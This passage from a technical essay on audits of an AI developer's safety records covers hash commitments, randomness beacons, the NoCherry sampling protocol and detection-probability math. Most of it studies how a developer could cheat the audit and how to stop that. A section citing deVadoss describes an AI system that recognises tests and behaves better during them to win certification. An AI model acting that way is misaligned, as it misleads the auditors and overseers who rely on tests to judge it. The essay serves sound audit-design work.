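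Longer records are not much safer. Suppose an unsalted entry consists of a test name, a model, a date and a score. With 1,000 possible names, 50 models, 92 dates and 1,000 scores, there are 4.6 billion possible entries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the speed of specialised hashing chips at 200 trillion hashes a second. At that rate, one chip could hash every possible entry in about 23 microseconds.

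A salt prevents this because an outsider would have to guess it as well. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9901*, a specification for digital credentials that holders can show in part, recommends salts of at least 128 random bits. The same chip would need about 54 quadrillion years to try every 128-bit salt, and NoCherry's salts are twice as long.

Each record needs its own salt, drawn independently of the others. If two records shared a salt, opening one would let the auditor test guesses about the other. NoCherry's standard program derives all the salts in a commitment from one secret. This makes backups easier, but anyone who obtained the secret could test guesses against every record in the quarter. If the developer lost the salts, it could not open any records, and every record drawn would count as bad.

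### Separate leaves for separate fields

If the developer hashes a record as one file, it can only open the whole file. An approval might contain the model's name, the date, the decision, the approver's name and two pages of comments on a dangerous capability. An auditor who only wanted to know whether the approval came after the evaluation would have to see the whole record.

RFC 9901 solves the same problem for credentials. The issuer hashes each field's name and value with a salt unique to that field, then signs the set of hashes. In one of the specification's examples, a person with German, French and British nationality can prove the German nationality without revealing the other two. A developer could do the same by building a small tree for each record, with one leaf per field, and using its root in place of the encoded record in the main tree. The developer could then reveal a record's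 date and decision without revealing the comments.

The developer has to set this up when it commits, since it can't divide a record into fields afterwards. The extra storage is modest. If each of the 10,000 records has 20 fields, the developer needs 200,000 extra salts, which take up 6.4 megabytes. The developer should open some fields every time. RFC 9901 forbids the issuer of a credential to make a field hideable if a verifier needs it to judge whether the credential is valid, as it needs the expiry date. For a safety record, the equivalents would be the serial number, the record type and the date the event began. The rules on confidential opening should determine how much of the rest an auditor sees.

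### What outsiders can still learn

A commitment hides the contents of the records but not everything about them. With NoCherry, anyone can see the number of items, the proportion to be opened, the name and sequence number of the series, and any descriptive data the developer attaches. A series called "bioweapons-evals-Q3" would reveal what the records are about before any were opened. File sizes can also reveal information if the developer deposits encrypted copies of its records with a third party. Hashes are all the same length, but an unusually large encrypted file probably contains a long transcript. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) describes this problem in medical and financial records and proposes evidence entries of a fixed size.

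Numbers and timing are harder to hide. On the forum LessWrong, on a page of short posts headed *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, one poster suggested that AI companies could publish hashes of their agents' trajectories (the logs of what the agents did) almost in real time. If a trajectory later looked suspicious, its early hash would make it more credible. But the poster thought that critics might still accuse the company of planting a false trajectory, and that the hashes might reveal other information.

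Another participant asked what information that could be, apart from the number of trajectories, which the company could disguise by also publishing hashes of random strings. The poster replied that total volumes and their trends would show how much AI labour a company was using, and that changes over the day would show even more. For example, if activity fell sharply whenever the staff were offline, outsiders could infer that the agents still needed a lot of human attention. The poster conceded that this fear might be exaggerated, but thought it generally safer for a company to reveal less.

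The fear seems justified if the developer publishes one hash per trajectory, since competitors would pay for this sort of information. The poster also worried that published hashes would become a valuable target if somebody broke the hash function. This is less convincing, because a 32-byte hash is far too short to contain a long transcript, so no break could recover an unknown one from it. A break would be a greater danger to binding, because the developer might then prepare two records with the same hash.

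The other participant also proposed publishing one short commitment to the whole log every 50 milliseconds, even when nothing had happened. That would hide the volume, but it would mean publishing 1.7 million values a day, far more than an audit of safety records needs.

### How often to publish

A single commitment at the end of the quarter would leak the least, but it would leave the records unprotected for too long. The proofs in *AUDITA* (2026), a system for tracing harm caused by groups of AI agents, cover only periods that the operator has already sealed with a published commitment. Before a period is sealed, whoever controls the recorder can delete its entries. If the invented developer commits only on 14 October, it could remove a failed evaluation from 2 July at any time in the intervening fifteen weeks. Racioppi (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in *Mandato*, a system for controlling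 what AI agents may do, and suggests shorter intervals or a second party to co-sign the log.

Publishing a root every midnight is a reasonable compromise. The developer should leave out the count and give it to the auditor in confidence. It also needs to add at least one dummy leaf every night, because otherwise an unchanged root would reveal that there were no new records.

Nightly publication is cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated from 100 trial transactions on a test network that putting the commitments for 100,000 events on a public blockchain, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30. Each batch produces one published value, making 1,000 in total, so 92 nightly values would cost about 21 cents at the same rate. But their system closes a batch when it is full, so a busy hour produces more published values than a quiet one. Closing batches at fixed times avoids this.

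Certificate logs use a method that could also cover the hours before midnight. Under RFC 9162, when a log accepts a certificate, it immediately returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. A developer's logging system could give the same kind of receipt to the engineer who starts an evaluation. If the evaluation never reached the list, the engineer could use the receipt to prove that it should be there.

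### Dummy leaves and the sample

If the developer also wants to hide its quarterly total, it can pad the list to a fixed size, say 16,384 leaves, with dummy leaves that stand for no record. Outsiders will see the same number of leaves whether the quarter produced 9,000 records or 16,000. Every inclusion proof will also have exactly 14 hashes, whereas if the tree's size varied with the number of records, N, the length of a proof would roughly indicate N.

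With 6,384 dummies among the tree's 16,384 leaves, a draw of 300 leaves would contain only about 183 real records on average. If 50 records are bad, the chance of drawing at least one would fall from 78 percent to 60 percent. The auditor could compensate by drawing about 492 leaves, or in general m × (N + D)/N, where D is the number of dummies. A neater method is to open leaves in random order until 300 real records have come up. Those 300 are a random sample of the 10,000 real records, so every detection probability is the same as without dummies.

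The auditor also needs to tell a dummy from a record that the developer would rather not show. RFC 9901 recommends dummies, which it calls decoy digests, where the number of fields could reveal information. But its decoys are hashes of random numbers and have no opening, so in an audit a developer could refuse to open an awkward record and claim it was a decoy.

To fix this, the developer makes each dummy by hashing the leaf tag, a fresh salt and an agreed word such as DUMMY, so that the dummy can be opened later. If the draw selects a dummy, the developer hands over the salt and the inclusion proof, and the auditor checks that the tag, salt and word hash to the leaf. The developer can't pass off a real record as a dummy, since it would have to find a salt that made DUMMY hash to that record's leaf. If a selected leaf opens neither as a record nor as a dummy, the auditor counts it as a record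 that the developer could not produce. This rule also catches a developer that puts an invented hash in the list to reserve a place for a record it hasn't written yet.

A developer could still write DUMMY in place of a bad record before committing. The auditor has to look for this omission, like any other, with the serial numbers and computing logs. Dummies also make re-drawing the sample easier. Karamuk and colleagues point out that changing one dummy item produces a different commitment and therefore a different sample, so the rule of one commitment per quarter has to be strict.

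Hiding the quarterly total also conflicts with publishing the result. If the auditor reports that each record had a 3 percent chance of selection in a sample of 300, anyone can work out that N was 10,000. The developer would probably do better to publish N each quarter and use dummies only for the nightly roots, since a quarterly total reveals much less about how a company works than 92 nightly totals.

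### Corrections and successive roots

Even honest records contain mistakes. Suppose an approval of 12 August names the wrong version of a model, and somebody notices on 3 September. If the developer edited the approval, it would no longer match its hash. The developer should instead add a new record with the number of the old one, the correction, the reason, and the name of whoever made the correction. Racioppi's rule for Mandato is that "history is corrected by appending, never by editing". The same rule applies to late approvals. In Mandato, a manager can approve an action after the system has refused it, but the refusal stays in the log.

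A correction counts as a record, so the draw can select it. If the draw selects the original, the developer should open the correction with it. The auditor then checks when the developer committed the correction. One committed before the draw is routine, but one first committed after the draw had selected the original deserves much less weight.

Sometimes the developer must delete data, for example if a privacy law entitles a former employee to have their name removed from an approval record. If each field has its own leaf, the developer can destroy the name and its salt, keep the hash, and add a record explaining the deletion. It can still open the rest of the approval record.

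The developer also has to show that each night's list contains everything in the previous one. RFC 9162 describes a short consistency proof for this. In the tree of eight records, suppose the developer published a root on Monday after the first four records and another on Tuesday after all eight. Monday's root is E. On Tuesday the developer supplies one hash, F, and anyone can check that E and F together give the new root, which means the first four records are unchanged. For a list of 10,000 records, the proof takes at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

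A new quarter starts a new tree, so the developer needs to link the quarters as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues link successive batches by hashing each new root together with the value published before it. For the third quarter this would be

V3 = H(root 3 ‖ V2),

where V2 is the value published for the second quarter. If the developer later altered or dropped the second quarter's list, V2 would change and V3 would no longer fit.

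The links protect only the records that come before the latest hash held by someone outside the company. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI-assisted genetic design, keeps its log in a similar chain, and its documentation explains the weakness. If someone cuts off the end of a chain, the rest is still a valid chain. Someone who controls both the log and the program that checks it can also rewrite the log from any point and recompute all the later hashes. The remedy is to give an outsider the latest hash and the number of entries.

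The developer could also keep two versions of the list and show one root to the auditor and another to a regulator. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), which uses a similar log for the records behind an AI's account of a person's life, notes that a Merkle log alone does not guarantee that everyone sees the same version. The auditor and the regulator should therefore get each root from the same public place, with independent proof of when the developer published it, and compare the roots they received.

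## Drawing the sample so that neither side can steer it

The developer must commit to its records before anyone can know which ones will be drawn. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* that a producer who can predict a quality-control sample can falsify every item outside it and still pass. They add that an auditor who secretly controls the sample can, with an insider's help, choose how many faulty items to find.

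Someone who can choose how the sample is drawn can still hide bad records, even if the records were fixed first. NIST's beacon publishes a new random value every minute, or 1,440 a day. If 100 of the invented developer's 10,000 records are bad, a random sample of 300 misses all of them about 5 percent of the time. About 72 of the day's values would give a sample with no bad records, and an auditor who favors the developer could pick one of those and claim to have planned to use it all along.

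Kelsey and colleagues want users to specify everything about the draw in advance: the beacon, exactly which of its values they will use, the list they will sample from, the number of items, the program that turns the value into a selection, and what happens if the beacon fails. Users who haven't published these choices should at least use the value from a default time, noon UTC and preferably on the first of the month, so that nobody suspects them of trying many values.

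When the hypothetical developer commits to its third-quarter list on 14 October, it could also publish a short statement that the audit will open 300 of the 10,000 records and that the selection program will use the NIST beacon value for noon UTC on 15 October. The statement would include the program's hash. If the beacon emits nothing at noon, the program would use the next valid value. The program must always select the same 300 records from the same list and beacon value, so that anyone can repeat the draw.

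### Where the random value comes from

The possible sources differ in whom outsiders have to trust and in how much of the draw they can re-check.

| Source | Whom outsiders must trust | What they can re-check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's choice | The developer | Nothing about the choice |
| The auditor's choice | The auditor | That the opened records match the commitment, but not that the choice was random |
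| Dice rolled in public | The witnesses | The calculation from the digits to the sample, but not the roll |
| NIST's beacon | NIST | The signature on the value, and the calculation |
| drand, a jointly run beacon | Enough of its operators not to collude | The signature on the value, and the calculation |
| The Merkle root alone | The developer | The calculation, but not how many other lists the developer tried first |

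*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) lets the auditor choose the sample. The system is for private benchmarks, whose owners want to prove that the test questions are good without publishing them. The owner commits to each question separately, the auditor picks some positions at random, and the owner opens the commitments at those positions. If fewer than 95 percent of the questions were good, the chance that 100 random picks would all be good is less than 0.6 percent.

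The auditor can rely on that figure because it chose the sample. But as Karamuk and colleagues point out, third parties can't re-check the selection. An auditor who wanted to keep a client could tell the developer the 300 positions before the developer committed to its records, and the published evidence would look the same as in an honest audit.

The two sides could instead jointly generate the seed, the starting value for the selection. Each picks a secret number and publishes a salted hash of it. Then both reveal their numbers, and a program hashes the two together to get the seed. If either number was random and secret, so is the seed. But whoever reveals second can work out the seed before revealing and refuse to continue, so the contract has to count a refusal against the side that refuses.

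This works well between two parties that distrust each other, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) describes the same difficulty in beacons that pool contributions from several participants. Outsiders can't tell from a number whether its author could have shared it beforehand. If all the participants are corrupt, they can control the output and still pass every check.

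Election auditors often use dice. Officials fix a list of all the ballots, called a manifest. They then roll dice in front of observers, and a program uses the digits as a seed to select ballots. Twenty throws of a ten-sided die give 10²⁰ possible seeds, too many for anyone to prepare for. Anyone can rerun the program later, but only those who saw the roll, or trust a recording of it, know that the published digits match it. For one developer and one auditor meeting four times a year, dice would be adequate if journalists or a regulator attended.

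A public randomness beacon lets people check the draw without attending it. Election audits were one reason NIST built its own. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that public randomness could be valuable for auditing voting machines. Each 512-bit value comes with a time stamp, a signature and the hash of the previous value, so NIST can't secretly replace an old one. The current version also links distant values directly, so someone re-checking a draw after 50 years would need fewer than 200 values to connect it to the latest one, instead of 26 million.

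The signature proves that the value came from NIST, but not that NIST produced it at random or kept it secret until noon. Kelsey and colleagues regard insiders as a main challenge. For example, a dishonest operator could calculate values far ahead and pass them to a friend. To limit this, their design lets the operator mix in unpredictable outside data from time to time, so that nobody can calculate values past the next insertion. They also recommend using more than one random number generator. NIST still labels the beacon a beta version and a prototype, so the fallback rule may be needed.

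drand spreads the trust over many operators. A group of organisations called the League of Entropy runs it, and its quicknet service has emitted a value every three seconds since August 2023. Each operator holds a share of a secret key. When enough of them sign the number of the current round, their signatures combine into one, and the hash of that signature is the random value. According to drand (2023), the service then needed 12 of its 22 operators.

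Only one valid signature exists for each round, so even 12 colluding operators couldn't choose the value. But they could calculate all the future values, which is just as bad for an audit. A developer that knew the value for 15 October could spend 13 October trying out lists until it found one that gave a clean sample.

A cautious auditor could use both beacons. Each NIST value includes the hash of a random number that NIST will reveal a minute later. Kelsey and colleagues use these hashes to combine two beacons so that the result is sound if either operator is honest. They leave combining beacons with different schedules to a later document, but the same idea should work with drand. The program would hash drand's noon value together with the number that NIST fixed at 11:59 and revealed at noon. The developer would then need help from both NIST and 12 drand operators to foresee the sample.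 NIST could still force a second draw by withholding its number after seeing drand's value, but everybody would notice that the number was missing.

The Merkle root is a bad source of randomness for a sampling audit, because the developer can calculate the root, and so the sample, before publishing anything. It may seem to make public randomness unnecessary, since it looks random, everyone can see it, and nobody can know it before the list is final. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) suggests this replacement in a system that proves facts about a model's training. The root of the committed data supplies the random bits, and hashing it again supplies more.

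### How NoCherry draws a sample

NoCherry, the program by Karamuk and colleagues, combines these pieces. It takes its random value from drand, and a set of independent servers confirms that the commitment came before that value. For the invented developer, a draw would go as follows.

1. List. The developer salts and hashes its 10,000 records and puts the hashes in a list. It adds the number of records, the share to open (30,000 per million), a name for the audit, and the number of drand's current round, called the anchor round. It signs the whole file.
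2. Register. The developer sends the file to all the servers at once. Each server checks the signature and notes the arrival time by its own clock. The servers see only hashes.
3. Wait. Every server uses the drand value two rounds after the anchor round. If the anchor is round 5,000, the value comes from round 5,002.
4. Make the seed. Each server combines the drand value with the hash of the signed file. This ties the sample to one particular list.
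5. Shuffle. A program uses the seed to select exactly 300 records.
6. Issue receipts. Each server returns a signed receipt with the arrival time, the drand value and the selected records. The developer then opens those records.
7. Verify. Anyone with the receipts and the opened records can check the signatures, repeat the selection and recompute the hashes. They don't need to contact the servers, so the evidence remains usable after the servers have gone. If a selected record is missing, the check fails.

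The shuffle in step 5 picks one of the 10,000 records and moves it to the front of the list, then picks one of the remaining 9,999, and stops after 300 picks. Each pick starts from a 64-bit number. For the first pick, dividing that number by 10,000 and using the remainder as the position would slightly favour the first 1,616 positions, because 2⁶⁴ is not a multiple of 10,000. The bias would be far too small to matter here, but the program removes it anyway by discarding the few numbers that cause it.

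NoCherry can also select each record separately, with a 3 percent chance for each. This suits a developer that registers records one at a time, but the sample size then varies and would usually fall between about 265 and 335. For a quarterly list, the shuffle is better because everyone knows in advance how many records the auditor must read.

The anchor round prevents servers from selecting different samples from the same file. If each server used the next drand value after the file arrived, one server could receive the file just before a new round and another just after, and the developer could then show whichever sample it preferred. With an anchor, the signed file determines the round. A server must refuse a file that arrives later than one second before that round is due, and may not switch to a later round.

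Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three servers on a local test system and the live drand beacon. They delayed some submissions so that the file reached the servers up to three seconds apart. Without an anchor, a one-second spread split the servers in 19 of 60 trials, and a three-second spread split them in all 60. Of the 211 splits, 208 also produced different samples.

The researchers made 1,890 submissions with an anchor, across 630 trials. The servers accepted 807, and servers that accepted the same file always agreed on the round. The acceptance rate was low partly because the researchers deliberately waited one to six seconds before submitting in 420 of the trials. When they submitted immediately and used their own clock to help choose the anchor, the servers accepted 97 percent. When they relied only on a public relay's report of the latest round, which was often out of date,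 acceptance fell to 70 percent.

These results are evidence that the servers agree, which follows from the rule anyway. They are weaker evidence of how often a submission would get through in practice, because the test did not include long-distance networks or clocks that drift apart.

NoCherry's client has between two and five seconds to reach every server, but a quarterly audit can allow more time. The invented developer and its auditor could agree to use a drand value from the following day, which would give the developer hours to register its list. The wait wouldn't help the developer cheat, because it can't change the list once it's registered and nobody knows the value in advance.

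NoCherry still depends on somebody to confirm when the file arrived. If the operators of every server the auditor relies on colluded with the developer, they could accept a list after the draw and backdate the receipts. One honest operator is enough to prevent this, provided the auditor insists on a receipt from every server. The auditor should therefore choose servers run by parties with different interests, such as a university, a regulator and a critic of the company. Publishing the commitment in a newspaper on 14 October would serve the same purpose for a draw on 15 October.

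### Drawing again until the sample is clean

A random draw doesn't help if the developer can secretly repeat it. Suppose the developer registers several versions of its list, which differ only in the order of the records or in one salt. The same random value then selects a different sample from each version. Once the value is known, the developer looks at all the samples and shows the auditor only the receipt for a version whose sample is clean.

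One draw catches the developer with the detection probability, P. The developer needs only one clean sample, so g hidden attempts fail only if every one of them catches it. Since the samples are independent, this happens with probability P × P × ... × P, or P^g. The developer therefore escapes with probability

1 − P^g.

With 100 bad records among 10,000 and 300 openings, the probability P of opening at least one bad record is about 0.95, so the developer has a 5 percent chance of escaping detection on a single draw. If it can make hidden attempts, its chance of finding a draw that misses every bad record rises to 23 percent with five attempts, just over 50 percent with 14, and 99.4 percent with 100. It would need 20 attempts on average, or only four or five if there were 50 bad records.

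Karamuk and colleagues give figures for a list of 1,000 items, of which the owner opens 100. With ten bad items, five hidden attempts raise the chance of escaping detection from 35 to 88 percent. With 50 bad items, the chance rises about fivefold, from 0.45 to 2.2 percent, but remains small, so a larger sample gives some protection against a handful of attempts.

A rule of one commitment per quarter gives very little protection if the sample depends on the Merkle root alone. The developer can change a salt, compute the new root, and see which records that root selects, repeating this on its own computer until it finds a sample it likes. It then publishes only that list, which complies with the rule. With a beacon, the developer would have to register each version before the draw, and the registrations would leave traces.

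The attempts take very little time. At NoCherry's speed, salting and committing 10,000 records should take about 0.02 seconds, so 20 attempts would take less than half a second. If the auditor opened 1,000 records instead of 300, the developer would need about 40,000 attempts on average, which would take 13 minutes. A developer that changed only one salt each time could work much faster, because it would need to recompute only one path through the tree.

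To prevent the attack through sample size alone, the auditor would have to open enough records that no computer could find a clean sample. Cryptographers often aim for a probability of around 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. At that level, a computer trying a billion lists a second would need some 38 million years on average. With 100 bad records among 10,000, the auditor would have to open about 4,200 records to reach it. This is 14 times as many as with an unpredictable value from outside, and it would defeat much of the purpose of sampling.

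Publishing a root every night doesn't prevent this either. By 14 October the developer has published a root for every night of the quarter, so it can no longer change the salts or the order of the earlier records. But on the last night of the quarter it can still add a dummy leaf with any salt it likes, and each salt gives a different final root and therefore a different sample.

Deriving the random seed from several parties' Merkle roots only partly prevents steering. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system in which several computers run a language model and check one another's work. Each posts a Merkle root of its results, and a hash of all the roots then serves as the seed that determines which results the others check. A computer that posts early can't predict the seed, but the last to post can see all the other roots and, unless the system prevents it, try different versions of its own until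 the seed gives a favorable sample. An industry-wide audit that seeded its sample with the combined roots of six AI companies would have the same weakness.

The remedy is to hash the root together with a value that doesn't yet exist when the developer commits. *OVIG*, the system for checking training runs, does this with a block hash from a blockchain or a beacon value that becomes available only after the provider posts its commitments. The developer can still make as many lists as it likes before committing, but it can't tell which of them will produce a clean sample.

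### One name and one draw

The outside value forces the developer to register its attempts, and the audit rules must then ensure that only one attempt counts. In NoCherry, each audit's name consists of the developer's signing key, a series name and a number, such as "safety-records, 3". A server accepts only one commitment under each name. The auditor fixes the name and the servers before the draw, and accepts the audit only if every one of those servers has issued a matching receipt.

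Suppose the auditor requires receipts from three servers, two of which collude with the developer. Those two may accept 20 different lists under the same name, but the honest server will accept only the first it receives, so only that list can have all three receipts. If there are several honest servers and the developer sends them different lists, no list will have a full set.

The developer might still abandon a draw. It sees the drand value as soon as everyone else does, and can work out the sample before the auditor receives any receipts. If the sample looks bad, it could say that a server failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. This excuse would be plausible because, even with the better way of choosing anchors, 14 of 140 trials in the NoCherry tests did not complete at all three servers.

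Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor ask the servers directly what they registered. If any server holds a commitment that the developer signed under the agreed name, the audit must use that commitment. The audit fails if the developer can't produce all the receipts and openings for it, or if the servers hold two different commitments under that name. The auditor may allow a new name only if every server answers and none has a commitment under the old one. A server can't frame the developer by inventing a commitment, because the invented commitment would lack the developer's signature.

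Under this rule, an honest developer whose submission reaches only two of the three servers fails the audit through no fault of its own. But a more lenient rule would give every developer with a bad sample a reason to report a technical fault. It is better to allow a day between the commitment and the draw, so that honest developers can fix a failed registration before anyone knows the sample. A developer with a real fault can ask for a second audit, but the first should stay on the public record as failed.

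A name also has to be tied to a specific party. Anyone can create a new signing key in a moment, so a developer could run 20 audits under 20 keys and show the auditor only one. The contract should fix the key along with the name and cover subsidiaries, since a company could otherwise have one of them register the same records.

A single developer with a quarterly audit can get the same protection more simply. The contract specifies one public place for the commitment, such as a particular newspaper or blockchain account, and makes the first root published there each quarter binding. Everyone can then see how many roots the developer published. If the developer finds a mistake in the list after the draw, it must still open the 300 records selected by the first root and the beacon value.

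### Choosing the sample before the records exist

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes the reverse order, in which the auditor chooses the sample before the period begins and keeps it secret. The auditor publishes a commitment to the sample, so that it can't switch samples later, and reveals the sample when the period ends.

deVadoss is concerned with AI systems in use rather than with safety records. An AI system that recognises a test may behave better during the test than at other times. In the proposal, the auditor selects some of the system's ordinary tasks in advance and judges the results afterwards. The system has no way to tell which tasks count, so its failure rate on them is a fair estimate of its failure rate in general.

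He calculated how much this could matter for a system that should fail at most 5 percent of its tasks. The auditor checks 400 tasks and certifies the system if it fails no more than 11. Suppose the system really fails 6 percent of the time, but recognises every test and fails 60 percent less often on those. It would then have a 74 percent chance of being certified. The chance falls to about 9 percent if it recognises half of the tests, and to 0.2 percent if the tasks are selected secretly in advance. He calculated these figures from assumed failure rates and did not test a real AI system.

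If staff at the hypothetical developer knew in July that the auditor would open record 70,412, they would probably take more care over that evaluation, or at least over its paperwork. The usual order prevents this because the value that selects the records doesn't exist until 15 October. Choosing records in advance adds nothing if the auditor only reads them afterwards.

Drawing the sample in advance is useful if the auditor needs to act while the work is still going on. For example, the auditor might want an independent copy of the raw output of some evaluations on the night they run, before anyone at the developer can edit it. The auditor must then hide which evaluations it has chosen, since requesting a particular output would reveal the choice. One way to hide it is to have the logging system send every output to a store outside the developer's control, which keeps only the chosen ones.

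The auditor also doesn't know in July how many records the quarter will produce, so it can't pick 300 positions out of 10,000. It can commit to a secret key and hash the key together with each serial number as it comes up. If the hash falls in the lowest 3 percent of possible values, the record is in the sample. At the end of the quarter it reveals the key, and anyone can check that the auditor followed the rule.

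The weakness of this method is that somebody could leak the key during the three months it has to stay secret. If the developer learned the key in July, it could keep every bad record out of the sample, and the published evidence would show no sign of this. Outsiders can confirm that the auditor used the key it committed to, but not that it kept the key secret. A beacon value for 15 October is much harder to leak.

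An advance selection therefore works best as an addition to the beacon draw. The auditor could secretly choose 50 evaluations for same-night copies and still use the beacon to select 300 records in October. If the advance selection had fewer problems than the beacon sample quarter after quarter, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the secret list had leaked.

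## How many records to open

The auditor and developer must fix the sample size, m, before the beacon value appears. Each extra record takes time to read and exposes more of the developer's confidential work, so the two sides need to know how much it adds to the chance of finding a breach. That depends mainly on k, the number of bad records, which the auditor doesn't know. In practice, they decide how many bad records the audit should be able to catch and how reliably, and calculate m from that.

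### The detection formula

Suppose two of ten records are bad and the auditor opens three at random. There are 120 equally likely ways to choose the three, and 56 of them include only good records. The auditor therefore sees no bad records with probability 56/120, or about 47 percent. The detection probability, which is the chance of opening at least one bad record, is about 53 percent.

The same reasoning works for a list of any length. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

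P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m).

For 10,000 records the numbers of combinations are enormous, though a computer handles them easily. There is also a shortcut, which looks at the bad records one at a time. If the auditor opens 300 of the invented developer's 10,000 records, any particular bad record has a 3 percent chance of selection and a 97 percent chance of staying closed. If there are ten bad records, the chance that all ten stay closed is about 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, or 74 percent, so P is about 26 percent. In general,

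P ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)^k.

The shortcut slightly understates P. If one bad record is among the 9,700 unopened ones, the next can be in only 9,699 unopened places out of the remaining 9,999. The difference hardly matters on a long list. With 100 bad records, the shortcut gives 95.2 percent and the exact formula gives 95.3 percent.

The shortcut is exact if the program selects each record separately, as NoCherry can. Karamuk and colleagues show that, on a short list, this method can give a quite different P from opening a fixed number of records. If half of 100 records are bad and the auditor opens exactly one, P is 50 percent. If each record has its own 1 percent chance of selection, P is 39.5 percent, largely because 37 percent of such draws select nothing.

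Rearranging the shortcut gives the sample size for any detection probability the auditor wants:

m ≈ N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)).

The table gives exact figures for the invented developer's 10,000 records.

| Bad records (k) | Share of the list | P if the auditor opens 300 | Openings needed for P = 95% | Openings needed for P = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 3% | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% | 2,588 | 3,689 |
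| 50 | 0.5% | 78% | 581 | 878 |
| 100 | 1% | 95% | 294 | 448 |
| 500 | 5% | over 99.99% | 59 | 90 |

A sample of 300 can therefore reliably detect a bad practice that affects one record in a hundred, but not one that is much rarer. If a manager forged a single release approval and every other record was in order, the auditor would have to open 9,500 of the 10,000 records for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Changing how the uniform sample is drawn can't help, because the chance of selecting any particular record is always m/N. The auditor can do better only by sampling approvals at a higher rate than routine logs.

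### Why the share matters more than the length of the list

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects meat and poultry, chooses sample sizes without using population size. Its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives the chance of detecting a violation as p = 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the share of the population in violation and n is the number of samples. For a 95 percent chance of detection, inspectors need 59 samples if 5 percent of the population is in violation, 300 if 1 percent is, and 2,995 if 0.1 percent is.

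If 1 percent of the records are bad, each random opening has about a 1 percent chance of hitting one, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. The chance that 300 openings all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The length of the list matters slightly because an auditor never opens the same record twice, so each good record opened raises the share of bad ones among the rest. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad record, the auditor needs to open 258 records from a list of 1,000, 294 from 10,000, 298 from 100,000 and 299 from a million.

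When the sample is small compared with the list, the number of records needed for a 95 percent chance of detection is roughly three divided by the share of bad records. That gives 300 records for a share of 1 percent and 600 for 0.5 percent, close to the 581 in the table.

But the rule helps only if the number of bad records grows along with the list, and the number of the most serious ones may not. A company that automates its testing could log ten times as many evaluation runs next year while approving the same 40 releases a quarter. If ten records were bad in both years, opening 300 would give the auditor a 26 percent chance of finding at least one this year, but only a 3 percent chance next year. To keep the 26 percent chance, the auditor would have to open 3,000. The contract should therefore require the sample size to be reset whenever the list grows, based on which kinds of record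 account for the growth.

### How small a sample can still deter

The auditor may not need a 95 percent chance of detection if a much smaller chance is enough to deter the developer. Karamuk and colleagues consider a developer that gains G if one bad record escapes detection and loses R if the audit catches it. If the developer cares only about its average outcome, it does at least as well by being honest when the chance of detection is at least G/(G + R). With a 10 percent chance of detection, the loss must be at least nine times the gain, and with a 5 percent chance, at least 19 times.

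For the invented developer, a single bad record has a 3 percent chance of selection, so the loss from being caught would have to be about 32 times the gain to deter a breach. The threat of losing their job might stop an engineer from skipping some paperwork. A penalty is much less likely to stop a company from releasing a major model before its evaluations are finished, because few penalties would be 32 times what the company gained by beating a competitor to market. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the odds and expects to be penalized if caught. Deterrence is therefore a reason to accept a small sample for minor breaches that the contract punishes heavily, but not for the most important decisions.

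### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor opens 300 of the 10,000 records and all 300 are good. The auditor can rule out large numbers of bad records with some confidence, but can't conclude that all 10,000 are good. If 98 of the records were bad, slightly more than 95 percent of possible samples of 300 would include at least one. The auditor would usually report, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 97 of the 10,000 records are bad, or just under 1 percent.

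If an auditor opens m randomly chosen records and finds none bad, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of bad records is about 3/m, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If a share v of the records is bad, the chance that all m opened records are clean is about (1 − v)^m, which is close to e^(−vm) when v is small. That chance is about 5 percent when vm = 3, so v = 3/m gives the bound. So 300 clean records give a bound of 1 percent, 600 give 0.5 percent, and 3,000 give 0.1 percent.

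Financial auditors look up the same bound in printed tables. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from the American accountants' guide to audit sampling, gives an upper limit of 1.0 percent for 300 items with no deviations. One deviation raises the limit to 1.6 percent, and two raise it to 2.1 percent.

Plant and timber inspectors face the same limitation. According to guidance from NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, sampling can never prove that a pest is absent. It can only show, with a known level of confidence, that the pest is rarer than some stated level. For safety records, even a low level may allow serious problems. A clean sample of 300 still leaves 97 bad records possible. Those could include all 40 release approvals, and nearly 30 percent of random samples of that size contain no approvals.

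The 95 percent describes how the audit would perform if a given number of records were bad, but people easily misread it as the probability that the developer complied. To estimate that probability, the auditor must also estimate how likely compliance was before the audit and how many bad records a dishonest developer would have.

Suppose an auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that the developer has no bad records and that it has exactly 100. If the developer has 100, the probability of a clean sample is only 4.7 percent. After a clean sample, the auditor should put the probability of no bad records at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.047), which is about 96 percent. An auditor who starts at 10 percent should end at about 70 percent after the same sample.

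Now suppose the alternative to full compliance is one forged approval instead of 100 bad records. The audit would miss it 97 percent of the time, so an auditor who was 50 percent confident of full compliance before seeing a clean sample should be only 51 percent confident afterward. A developer hiding one serious breach could therefore pass the audit, truthfully publish the clean result, and give the public almost no information about the breach. The auditor can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by reporting the bound as a number of records ("up to 97 of the 10,000 could be bad") and not stating that the developer is 95 percent likely to have complied.

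### When reviewers miss bad records

With review sensitivity d, the chance that the auditor both opens a particular bad record and recognises it is d × m/N, so the chance of at least one finding is about

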